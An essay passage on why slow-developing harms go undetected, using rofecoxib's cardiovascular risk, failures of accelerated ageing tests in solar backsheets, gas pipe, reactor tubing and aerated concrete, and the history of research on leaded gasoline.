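Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, relieved pain as well as older anti-inflammatory drugs did and caused fewer stomach ulcers. It went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

Merck had tested rofecoxib on far more people than the ICH guideline required. In eight trials with a total of 5,435 osteoarthritis patients, those taking rofecoxib, placebo or older painkillers had similar rates of heart attacks and other events caused by blood clots. A later pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients found no significant increase in these events over placebo, but the patients contributed only a little over 14,000 person-years, an average of about six months each.

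The first strong warning came in 2000 from the VIGOR trial, which compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5 per cent of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck's researchers favoured the second explanation, since naproxen has a mild effect on clotting like that of aspirin. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. In April 2002 a warning about heart attacks and strokes was added to rofecoxib's label, and sales continued.

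Merck's APPROVe trial settled the question, although it was designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, which can turn into cancer. That required comparing the drug with a placebo for three years. The trial assigned 1,287 people to rofecoxib and 1,299 to placebo. An outside committee that did not know who had taken which judged each suspected heart attack, stroke or clot.

In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) counted 46 patients with cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 person-years, so the risk with rofecoxib was nearly twice as high. The safety board's advice led Merck to end the trial about two months early and withdraw the drug.

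Ordinary doctors had not noticed because the difference would have been small among any one doctor's patients. A doctor with 100 patients like those in the trial would have seen three or four events over about two and a half years if they all took rofecoxib, instead of two. Among the ICH minimum of 100 people followed for a year, there would have been one or two events on rofecoxib and perhaps one without it.

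Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They multiplied 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. But the trial patients took a tablet every day, for 2.4 years on average, while many ordinary users took the drug only when they were in pain. The true number was probably well below 1.3 million, though still very large.

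### Did the risk begin after 18 months?

Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. Merck used this finding to argue that people who had taken the drug for less time had little to worry about. The researchers chose to split the results at 18 months only after seeing the data.

| | Months 0 to 18 | Months 19 to 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib: patients with events (rate per 100 person-years) | 22 (1.33) | 24 (1.71) |
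| Placebo: patients with events (rate per 100 person-years) | 20 (1.13) | 6 (0.38) |
| Relative risk (95 per cent interval) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

Much of the late difference comes from the placebo group. Its rate fell by two-thirds in the second half of the trial, even though the patients were getting older, while the rofecoxib rate rose by less than a third. The fall may have been due to chance, since the placebo group had only six events in that period. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk in the second half would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45. The confidence interval for the first 18 months also extends to 2.15, so the early results are compatible with the doubling of risk that the trial found overall.

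In the rofecoxib group, 32 per cent of patients stopped their tablets before the trial ended, compared with 25 per cent on placebo. High blood pressure was the side effect that most often made people stop, in 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo. The researchers counted events only up to 14 days after the last dose. If the people who reacted badly to rofecoxib were also the most likely to have heart attacks, the researchers stopped counting events in some of the patients whose results would have been most informative.

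In Merck's trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer's disease, researchers could have counted deaths after patients stopped the drug, because the safety analysis plan covered that period. This coverage allowed Psaty and Kronmal (2008) to reanalyse deaths both on and off treatment.

In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the APPROVe paper, which had misdescribed the statistical test behind its claim that the risk changed over time. Physician's First Watch (2006) reports that the journal's statistical consultant found the data could not show that courses shorter than 18 months were safe. According to HealthDay, the cardiologist Steven Nissen wrote that newly released figures showed the two groups beginning to diverge after four to six months. Merck stood by its account.

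The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.79 that did not change much over time. The researchers had tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment ended, and they obtained data on these events for 84 per cent. They concluded that the data were consistent with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped the drug.

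Other evidence points to an early start, so there was probably never an 18-month threshold. In APPROVe, blood pressure had risen by the fourth week, and heart failure and related conditions became more common on rofecoxib after about five months. By the end, they had affected 17 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo. In British medical records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a raised risk among people who had taken the drug continuously for three to six months.

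If so, rofecoxib had a short latency and a long detection lag. Longer trials helped mainly because they collected more events, and a larger placebo-controlled trial lasting six months or a year might have found the harm just as well. With DES, enrolling more patients could not have revealed the harm any sooner.

### Could medical records have caught it sooner?

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practitioners' records to find when rofecoxib's harm first became detectable. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure between 1999 and 2004 with 10,745 similar users who had not. Like Herbst's, this was a case-control study, but it relied on written prescriptions rather than mothers' memories. People currently taking the drug had an 18 per cent higher risk than those who had stopped more than six months before. The link became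 statistically significant after three years of sales.

The researchers also checked whether each patient was more likely to have been taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of differences between people, such as smoking habits or genes. They found an 83 per cent higher risk with rofecoxib and a clear signal after two years, more than three years before the withdrawal.

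The two-year signal is less reliable than it seems. The estimate at that point was nearly four times the normal risk, compared with 1.8 times in the full data and 1.9 times in APPROVe. Sales of a new drug usually grow after launch, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues point out that this method exaggerates the risk during such growth, because people are then more likely to be taking the drug in any later period, with or without a heart attack.

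The researchers also knew which drug and which disease to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have had to screen hundreds of drugs against hundreds of diseases, and many apparent links would have been due to chance. In a reconstruction with seven European databases, researchers used a method that starts without any particular suspicion and still found rofecoxib's link to heart attacks four years earlier than voluntary reports did. But they had picked rofecoxib because they already knew about the link, so the result gives little indication of how many false alarms the method would raise.

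National statistics might also have shown a sign of the harm. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that American hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 per cent while rofecoxib was on sale, and that they rose and fell with prescriptions for the drug. Stays for appendicitis, pneumonia and one kind of aneurysm showed no such pattern, so a general rise in hospital use is an unlikely explanation. But a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks could have caused part of the rise, and national data can't show whether the people who took the drug were the ones who had heart attacks.

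## Accelerated ageing tests: materials that passed and later failed

An accelerated ageing test puts a material under extra stress, such as heat or load, to reproduce years of deterioration in much less time. Most of the reactions that weaken plastics, metals and glues run faster in the heat, so a few weeks in an oven can do the damage of several years of ordinary use. Companies that sell solar panels or gas pipes depend on such tests because they can't wait 25 years to find out whether a product lasts that long.

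### Heat in place of time

The usual formula goes back to Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist who described in 1889 how temperature changes the speed of a reaction. Molecules need a minimum energy to react, the activation energy (Ea), and more of them have it when the material is hotter. The acceleration factor (AF) is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for. *Accelerated Life Testing* gives it as:

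AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Suppose a part will spend its life at 25°C, and engineers test it at 85°C for 1,000 hours (about six weeks).

1. The temperatures are 298.15 and 358.15 kelvin, so 1/T_use − 1/T_test is 0.000562.
2. Dividing by k gives 6.52.
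3. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the factor is exp(0.7 × 6.52), or 96. The 1,000 hours stand for 96,000 hours, which is about 11 years.
4. If the activation energy is 0.5 eV, the factor is exp(0.5 × 6.52), or 26. The same 1,000 hours stand for about 3 years.

The same oven test on the same part, with the same result, can give different predicted service lives depending on the activation energy used in the calculation. An engineer who takes that value from a handbook is therefore also choosing the prediction. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* warns that an assumed activation energy alone determines the acceleration factor.

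Engineers can instead measure the activation energy by testing at two high temperatures and comparing the lifetimes, but small errors in the measurement grow when they extrapolate down to normal use. Raising the oven from 85°C to 105°C makes parts with an activation energy of 0.7 eV fail 3.3 times as fast, while parts with 0.5 eV fail 2.4 times as fast. With a dozen parts in each oven and widely scattered failure times, engineers can easily mistake one ratio for the other and promise 11 years instead of 3.

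Engineers who work with hot metal use a related shortcut. Metal under a steady load at high temperature slowly stretches until it breaks, a process called creep. In 1952 Larson and Miller, of General Electric, proposed that for a given load the quantity P = T × (C + log10 t) has the same value at every temperature. T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the time to failure in hours, and C is a constant, usually about 20. Suppose a boiler tube must last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, at 550°C (823 kelvin). Then P is 823 × (20 + 5), or 20,575. At 620°C (893 kelvin) the same P corresponds to about 1,100 hours, so a tube that survives for 46 days at 620°C passes. If C is really 18, surviving those 46 days is equivalent to lasting less than 8 years at 550°C.

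According to *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006), engineers typically justify extrapolating from accelerated tests to normal use "(correctly or incorrectly)" by physical models or experience. The extrapolation is sound only if the part fails in the test the same way it would fail in use. A plastic that softens at 80°C, for example, will fail in an 85°C oven by softening, which would never happen on a shelf. The manufacturer loses a good product, but customers suffer little harm.

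Missing a failure is much worse, and testing with heat can make it more likely. Most products can fail in several ways, each with its own activation energy. If one reaction in the part above has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and another has 0.3 eV, the test that simulates 11 years of the first reaction simulates less than 10 months of the second. Heat alone also can't cause damage that needs sunlight, moisture and load together. In the Weibull formula, testing more units can make up for a short test, but this doesn't help if the test never starts the damage.

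### Solar panels: light, heat and cold together

The back of a typical solar panel is a plastic sheet that insulates the wiring. Around 2010 many manufacturers used a cheap, recyclable sheet called AAA, with three layers based on polyamide (nylon). According to NIST, the American standards institute, panels with this sheet passed IEC 61215, the international standard for solar panels. The standard's best-known ageing test keeps panels at 85°C and 85 per cent humidity for 1,000 hours.

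Polyamide backsheets on solar panels began to crack after as little as four years outdoors, and more than 90 per cent failed within seven, according to *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* (Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues, 2021). A cracked backsheet can cause electric shocks or arcing, so many owners had to replace whole panels. *Minimizing crack propagation in cracked PV backsheets* estimates that 11 to 12 gigawatts of polyamide-backed panels were installed between 2010 and 2015, which is roughly 40 million panels of the size then common. The backsheet manufacturer went bankrupt, which made warranty claims harder.

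Owen-Bellini and colleagues compared several ways of ageing the backsheet. They kept one sample in the dark at 90°C for 2,000 hours and another under ultraviolet light at 45°C for 1,500 hours, and neither changed much. They also put small panels in a chamber that combined light, humidity, water spray, mechanical load and temperature swings between −20°C and 90°C. After 184 days, one panel's backsheet had cracked right through. That backsheet had received less than a quarter of the ultraviolet dose of the light-only sample and fewer hours at 90°C than the heat-only sample.

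Ultraviolet light breaks down the sheet's surface, and tiny cracks form. This breakdown is fast only when the sheet is also hot. Heat and damp change the structure of the core, which probably makes it easier to crack. When the temperature then falls, the sheet shrinks, and the tension extends the cracks through its whole thickness. The standard tests did not combine these stresses in a way that would reproduce this failure.

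The chamber did not reproduce the field damage exactly. Its panel cracked over the metal ribbons that connect the solar cells, while panels from Rome and Bergamo cracked in the gaps between cells. Other panels have cracked over the ribbons outdoors, however. The chamber was also slow. Cracks took about 160 days to appear, compared with four years or more outdoors, which is only about nine times as fast. At that rate, testing for 25 years of use would take almost three years. The chamber's designers deliberately avoid any stress that could not occur outdoors.

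Commercial laboratories now run tests of this kind too. Kiwa PVEL's *Backsheet Durability Sequence* exposes solar panels to ultraviolet light, then cycles of heat and cold, then damp and frost, and repeats the series twice. The lab's staff look for tiny cracks at 10 times magnification because panels with obvious cracks can still pass the usual electrical leakage test. The inspection follows an international specification from 2021.

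PVEL's *Backsheet Durability Sequence White Paper* reports that a low-cost polyamide sheet from 2009, known for degrading quickly outdoors, did badly in the test sequence, while some other polyamide sheets did well. The test can therefore separate good polyamide sheets from bad ones. But the laboratory designed it to reproduce failures already seen on rooftops, and a new material may fail differently.

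### Gas pipe: a straight line that bent

American gas companies had about 9,200 miles of plastic pipe in 1965 and about 215,000 miles by 1982, mostly polyethylene. DuPont's Aldyl A was one of the best-known brands. *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), a report by the American accident investigator NTSB, explains how manufacturers rated the strength of these plastics. In January 1963 their trade body, the Plastics Pipe Institute, issued a procedure that used pressure instead of heat to speed up testing.

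Manufacturers put pipe samples under different pressures at 23°C and recorded how long each took to burst. Some burst within 10 hours, while at the lowest pressures at least one had to last 10,000 hours, a little over a year. They plotted stress against time on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line to the points, and extended it to 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

In these tests most pipes ballooned and then tore. In buried pipes, a small crack usually started where a rock, a fitting or settling soil pressed on the pipe, and it grew slowly through the wall with hardly any visible stretching. Once this crack growth takes over, strength falls much faster, so the line on a chart of strength against time bends downwards. For many early plastics the bend came between 10,000 hours, when the tests had ended, and 100,000 hours.

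The pipe's design formula also left out the loads that started the cracks. It included only internal pressure, with a general safety margin for everything else. Because polyethylene stretched so much in short tests, many engineers assumed it would stretch to relieve any local stress, as steel does.

In 1994 a plastic gas pipe made in 1970 cracked in Waterloo, Iowa, and the explosion killed six people. Two years later a DuPont pipe made in 1982 leaked propane into a building in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and 33 people died. Experts told the NTSB that brittle cracking might be the second most common cause of failure in older plastic gas pipe, after damage from digging.

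In January 1963, the same month the procedure was published, a researcher suggested in a paper that the line might bend. The gas company Minnegasco went further than the standards required and kept its samples under pressure until they failed. In March 1972 it rejected the plastic later involved in the Waterloo explosion, because none of the pipes made from it could consistently last 1,000 hours at 38°C. Another company had laid the Waterloo pipe in 1971.

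Union Carbide, which made that plastic, had started selling it with fewer test results than the procedure required. It relied partly on results for a similar black plastic, and the NTSB found that it had omitted some unfavourable results for the black plastic from its application to the institute. Union Carbide said that those results may have been invalid. The institute did not check the data that companies submitted.

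By the early 1980s the industry had realised that hotter tests made the bend in polyethylene's strength line appear much sooner. A 1985 paper used hot tests to check six polyethylenes. Those whose strength stayed on the straight line to 100,000 hours had performed well in the ground for up to 20 years, and the others had a poor or questionable record. The sample was small, but the test sorted all six correctly.

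From January 1986, 23 years after the first warning, the institute dropped every plastic that deviated from the line before 100,000 hours. ASTM adopted the rule in 1988.

Under ISO 9080, an international standard, manufacturers now pressurise pipes until they burst, in tests that run for about a year at several temperatures. They then fit a curve that allows for a bend and extrapolate to 50 years at 20°C. The standard also limits how far they can extrapolate. For example, a year of testing at 60°C can support a claim of at most 50 years at 20°C.

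A separate test measures resistance to slow crack growth directly by pulling on a notched piece of hot plastic until it breaks. Two samples of the Waterloo pipe lasted 0.6 and 0.7 hours, while many modern pipe plastics last more than 500 hours. Several gas companies told the NTSB that they knew of no brittle cracks in their modern polyethylene pipe.

The new rules did nothing about pipe already in the ground. In 1999 the American pipeline regulator, RSPA, warned gas companies about this pipe in *Potential Failures Due to Brittle-Like Cracking of Older Plastic Pipe*. Exponent (2024), an engineering consultancy, writes that thousands of miles of American gas lines still include Aldyl A, and that companies may struggle to locate it.

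### Alloy 600: the warning from a better test

In the steam generators of a pressurised water reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Designers made the tubes from Alloy 600, a nickel alloy with about 15 per cent chromium, because it resisted cracking by chloride far better than stainless steel. The alloy had passed laboratory tests in boiling magnesium chloride.

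At the end of the 1950s Henry Coriou, at the French Atomic Energy Commission, tested Alloy 600 in pure water at 350°C, and it cracked. His tests were closer to the conditions in a reactor than tests in magnesium chloride were (Feron, Guerre and Martin, 2020, *Stress corrosion cracking of Ni-base alloys in pressurized water reactors*). Reactor builders nevertheless used the alloy widely until the 1980s. American laboratories ran their own tests at about the same time as Coriou, and *The saga of Alloy 600 at the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique* (Pinard Legry, 2016) describes the results as contradictory.

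Coriou's test was a good accelerated test. Scott, who worked for the reactor builder Framatome, writes in *An Overview of Materials Degradation by Stress Corrosion in PWRs* that the cracking does not seem to change in kind between water at 300°C and steam at 400°C. He gives its activation energy as 44 kilocalories per mole, or 1.9 eV, so one hour at 350°C is equivalent to about four and a half hours at 325°C.

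Scott's formula also suggests why laboratories could disagree. The time to cracking falls with the fourth power of the stress, so doubling the stress makes cracks appear in a sixteenth of the time. The time to cracking also varies greatly with how the manufacturer heated the metal. Two laboratories testing slightly different samples for the same length of time could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

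The first cracks in working reactors appeared in the early 1970s, in tight bends and where manufacturers had rolled the tubes to fit, which left very high stresses in the metal. Operators expected steam generators to last for the reactor's 40-year licence, but they replaced some after only 8 to 12 years. Wade reports in *Steam Generator Degradation and Its Impact on Continued Operation* that by the end of 1994, operators in the United States had replaced 35 steam generators at 12 of 72 reactors and had closed three more reactors early at least partly because of steam generator damage.

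At Maine Yankee, inspectors found cracks in more than half the tubes, and the owner estimated the repair at $64 million, excluding the cost of replacement electricity. In 1993, operators had plugged only 0.9 per cent of all the tubes then in service, but that average did not show how badly some generators were damaged, and it excluded generators already scrapped. By mid-2000, 57 plants worldwide had replaced steam generators that had Alloy 600 tubes, according to NEI Magazine.

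Engineers eventually used the same temperature formula to plan inspections. The pressuriser, a tank that keeps the water from boiling, runs at 343°C, and at that temperature cracks should start in about a third of the time they take at 325°C. Cracks in its parts therefore gave some early warning of cracking in cooler parts.

Since 1989, most replacement steam generators have had tubes of Alloy 690, which contains about 30 per cent chromium. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues* reports that 73 per cent of American pressurised water reactors use heat-treated Alloy 690 tubes, and that none of these tubes has yet cracked from stress and corrosion. The record now covers more than three decades, but Feron and colleagues still ask whether the alloy is immune or takes decades longer to start cracking. If cracking takes long enough to start, the difference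 may not matter to a plant that closes after 60 years.

In January 2012, a recently installed replacement steam generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California leaked, even though its tubes were made of a better alloy. Inspectors found that the tubes had worn unexpectedly by rubbing against other parts, and the owner closed the plant permanently in 2013.

### Aerated concrete: no ageing test at all

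From the 1950s to the 1990s, British builders put planks of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) in the roofs of schools, hospitals and other public buildings. RAAC is full of tiny bubbles, which make it a good insulator and much lighter than ordinary concrete. The engineers who approved the planks relied on load tests and design rules based mainly on the strength of new planks. They had no accelerated test for the effects of forty years of roof leaks.

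Bubbles in the concrete let water reach the steel bars inside, and the bars rust if their protective coating fails. A plank can also break at the end if it rests on too narrow a ledge or if the steel stops short of the support. In the 1990s the Building Research Establishment found older roof planks that were sagging and cracking. It recommended regular inspection because it believed a plank would show visible damage before it became dangerous.

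In 2018 part of the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed with little warning, at a weekend when nobody was inside. The roof planks, made of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), failed near a support, so an inspector looking for a sagging ceiling could have missed the danger. At the end of August 2023, days before the start of term, the government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings or rooms containing RAAC. It also set aside about £700 million to deal with RAAC in hospitals by 2025.

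Many planks of the same age are still sound, so a building's age is a poor guide to its safety. Surveyors now look for leaks and measure how much of each plank rests on its support. They treat less than 75 millimetres as a serious risk, and a surveyor could have found a support that narrow as soon as the roof was finished.

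## Studies of exposed people: lead in gasoline

Researchers can age a plastic in an oven in weeks, but to learn what a chemical does to people over decades, they have to study people who already live or work with it. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

The additive was tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid. Each lead atom is bonded to four carbon groups, which let it dissolve in fuel. One part in about 1,300 was enough to stop an engine knocking. Because the lead would have fouled the engine, manufacturers added other chemicals that carried it out through the exhaust. A few hundred workers handled the concentrated liquid, but everyone near a road breathed fine lead particles from the exhaust.

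### Deaths at the plants, 1924

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey where workers made tetraethyl lead, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. The laboratory had only 49 workers, according to *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985). *Ethyl lead gas history* instead counts seven deaths there, along with ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline.

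These deaths showed that the concentrated liquid could kill within days or weeks, but gave little idea of what a much smaller dose of lead dust would do over decades.

The main study of exhaust at the time came from the US Bureau of Mines, which exposed animals to it for months and saw no effect. General Motors paid for the work, and a 1924 contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve any paper before the Bureau published it. The Bureau released its reassuring first results the day after the fifth man died.

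### The Surgeon General's conference, 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. On 20 May the Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, brought company officials, trade unionists and doctors together in Washington. The service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records what they said.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated the dose from street air using the amount of carbon monoxide in New York's streets and the amount of lead an engine would emit with it. He calculated that someone breathing that air for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead if all the lead left the exhaust. By an older estimate, one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained lead, cars would emit about 50,000 tons of lead a year. Over the next sixty years, actual emissions averaged more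 than twice that because Americans burned far more petrol.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati who worked for the industry, had examined men who handled leaded gasoline. For comparison, he had recruited men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold it. By the time of the conference, his laboratory had analysed samples from ten men in each group and, to his surprise, found lead in the unexposed men too. Aub's group at Harvard had found no lead in the stools of normal people, and none in the bones of 19 of 26 amputees. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, told the conference to disregard Kehoe's results, saying that something had gone wrong with the controls.

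Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed that it was dangerous. Henderson and several other doctors wanted the companies to prove it harmless before selling it. When a harm develops slowly, Kehoe's rule allows sales to continue until the harm has appeared and been detected. Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

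Supporters of leaded petrol also had reasonable arguments. Company officials said the additive saved oil, which they expected to run short. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, pointed out that cars killed more than 800 people a year in his city and nobody proposed banning them. He saw nothing in city health statistics to justify a ban on leaded petrol, but those statistics covered at most about two years of sales. Henderson's colleagues had also told him that other substances could stop knocking. If so, a delay would have mattered less than the companies claimed.

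Henderson thought the gap in the law mattered more than the fuel itself. The government could have regulated gasoline if it had been a food, but the Surgeon General could neither ban it nor spend money investigating it without an act of Congress.

### The 1926 committee: 252 men and two years

The conference asked that an expert committee report by 1 January 1926. Seven months was too short to expose new people and wait for the results, so the committee looked for men who had already used the fuel for some time. It found them in south-western Ohio, where leaded petrol had first come into general use. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study's design and results.

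James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, led a team that examined 252 men in five groups:

- 36 drivers whose cars ran on ordinary petrol
- 77 drivers whose cars ran on leaded petrol
- 21 garage and filling-station workers who handled ordinary petrol
- 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol
- 61 factory workers exposed to lead dust, whom the team included to check that its tests could detect lead

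Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew which group he was in. The team examined the men for symptoms, measured the lead in their stools and counted "stippled" red blood cells, which have dark specks that can be a sign of lead.

The two groups of drivers had almost identical results. The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had more lead in their stools and more stippled cells than those who didn't, and the most heavily exposed had the highest levels. But only 15 per cent of them reached 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with more than 80 per cent of the factory workers. Nobody in the petrol groups had recognisable lead poisoning.

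For its time this was a careful study, but it could rule out very little. By the rule of three, 134 exposed men without a case give an upper bound of about 1 in 45 on the rate of cases. For the 57 garage workers alone, the bound is about 1 in 19. Half the men had been exposed for no more than about two years, and the study included no women, children, or men unfit for work. The comparison between drivers was also weaker than it looked, because both groups worked in Dayton and breathed the same city air. Any lead that had spread through the city would have raised both groups' results, so the comparison could not detect it.

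The committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed it. Edsall, who had told the conference that the evidence showed a clear hazard, was one of the seven who signed the report.

The committee wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, and that conditions might change if leaded gasoline became widespread. It warned that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead it had observed could eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It insisted that the investigation continue and asked the Surgeon General to seek money for it from Congress.

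### Who did the follow-up

According to Rosner and Markowitz, the government didn't carry out the follow-up. Kehoe wrote that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry, not the public, should pay for further studies. He became medical director of Ethyl and head of a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and other companies supported. According to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), industry provided nearly all the money for lead research for about fifty years, and most of it went to Kehoe.

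In 1959 a new committee advised the Surgeon General on whether refiners could safely use more lead. It said it lacked the medical data to give a conclusive answer, and regretted that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926. It could have made a more objective decision if it had measurements of the lead in people's bodies since 1926. After receiving the committee's report, the Ethyl Corporation (1959) told its American customers that they could use up to four cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon. The average was then about two, and the regulations proposed in 1926 set a maximum of about three.

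Doctors in 1926 knew that lead was poisonous, but nobody had measured the effects of small doses over many years. For the next four decades, the person best placed to measure them worked for the companies that sold the lead.

### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in soil, plants and animals, so people have always absorbed some of it. He believed the body had adapted to cope with ordinary amounts, and that poisoning began only above a level that factory workers might reach but the public would not. He also gave adult volunteers measured doses of lead for long periods, by mouth or in the air they breathed, but these experiments could not reveal effects on young children.

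The argument depended on finding lead in people whom leaded gasoline had not reached. One of Kehoe's comparison groups was made up of workers who didn't handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same Dayton plant as those who did. When critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers as well. But the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe himself had measured and dismissed.

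Neither group could test for a threshold. If low doses do harm and everyone in a study receives them, the comparison group is already harmed, and the researcher records its condition as normal. To show that a low level is harmless, a researcher has to compare people at that level with people who have much less lead, and Kehoe had no such people.

His laboratory probably also contaminated the samples, since its chemicals, instruments and air all contained lead. If one person's sample contained 1 unit of lead and another's 10, and the laboratory added 30 to each, the results would be 31 and 40. A tenfold difference would look like a difference of less than a third.

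### Patterson's clean laboratory, 1965

In the 1950s, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth when he found far more lead in his chemicals and samples than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where everyone wore gowns and masks, and then measured how much lead the samples themselves contained.

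Patterson also looked for material that predated the pollution or lay beyond its reach. Needleman lists mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and ice from Greenland, where each layer preserves the lead that fell with its snow. The ice provided the historical baseline that the 1959 committee lacked. Patterson concluded that people of his day carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancient ancestors.

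In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe's "normal" levels were merely typical. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication, partly so that readers could see its faults. He accepted that people had changed the chemistry of their bodies, but he thought the body could cope with the extra lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short for humans to adapt.

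Patterson had strong evidence that people were exposed to lead, but much less that it made them ill. His measurements removed the main reason for believing that ordinary levels were safe. They did not refute the idea of a threshold below which lead is harmless, because a level a hundred times the natural one could still be below it.

Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that there was "not the slightest evidence" that city people were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937, and that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen. Needleman points out that the early samples came more often from industrial sites, which may explain the fall. Patterson cited another monitoring network's data, which showed lead rising there. He also reported that city dwellers' blood contained about 0.17 parts per million of lead, compared with 0.11 for people outside cities.

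In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson wrote that a group from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results, and that after he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew its long-standing contract with him. By then Needleman had spent years in a dispute over his own lead research, so he was not a neutral historian.

### Children's teeth, 1979

By the 1970s, researchers were asking whether lead harmed children who had no symptoms. Blood tests couldn't answer this well because they mainly reflect exposure over the past few weeks or months, and a child might have taken in the most lead years earlier. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, instead measured lead in baby teeth, which store it as they grow.

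In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had collected teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston, and they compared 58 children whose teeth had very high lead levels with 100 whose levels were very low. The testers didn't know which group a child was in. The high-lead group had an average IQ about 4.5 points lower, after allowing for the parents' IQ, education and several other differences. In the larger group, the more lead a child's teeth contained, the more likely teachers were to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

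A doctor examining one child could not notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points, but if every child loses that much, the share scoring below 70 nearly doubles. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the share rises from about 2.3 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. As with the extra heart attacks from rofecoxib, the harm is an increase in a problem that already has many other causes.

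A study with about 175 children in each of two groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. That is only about a hundred more people in total than Leake's team examined in 1925, when psychologists already had IQ tests. But researchers would have had to study children, and only after years of exposure.

Critics said that Needleman had wrongly excluded some children, tested many outcomes and not fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. The last objection is the most serious, because poor families often lived near busy roads and in homes with old lead paint. In 1991 two psychologists accused him of misconduct. Investigators found errors in his paper but cleared him, and the link between lead and IQ persisted when he reanalysed the data.

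Later researchers avoided some of these problems by following children from birth or infancy and testing their blood repeatedly. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven such studies, with 1,333 children in four countries. IQ was about 3.9 points lower at 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood than at 2.4. The loss per microgram was greatest at the lowest levels, the opposite of what Kehoe's threshold implied. The same pattern appeared in several countries where lead and poverty were linked in different ways. This makes it less likely that an unmeasured difference between families explains the result, though no single study can rule that out.

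### What happened when the lead came out

American cars began to use catalytic converters in the 1975 model year to meet limits on pollutants other than lead. Lead ruins the converters, so the new cars needed unleaded gasoline. The health case against lead was still in dispute, and much of the early reduction in its use came from the need to protect the converters.

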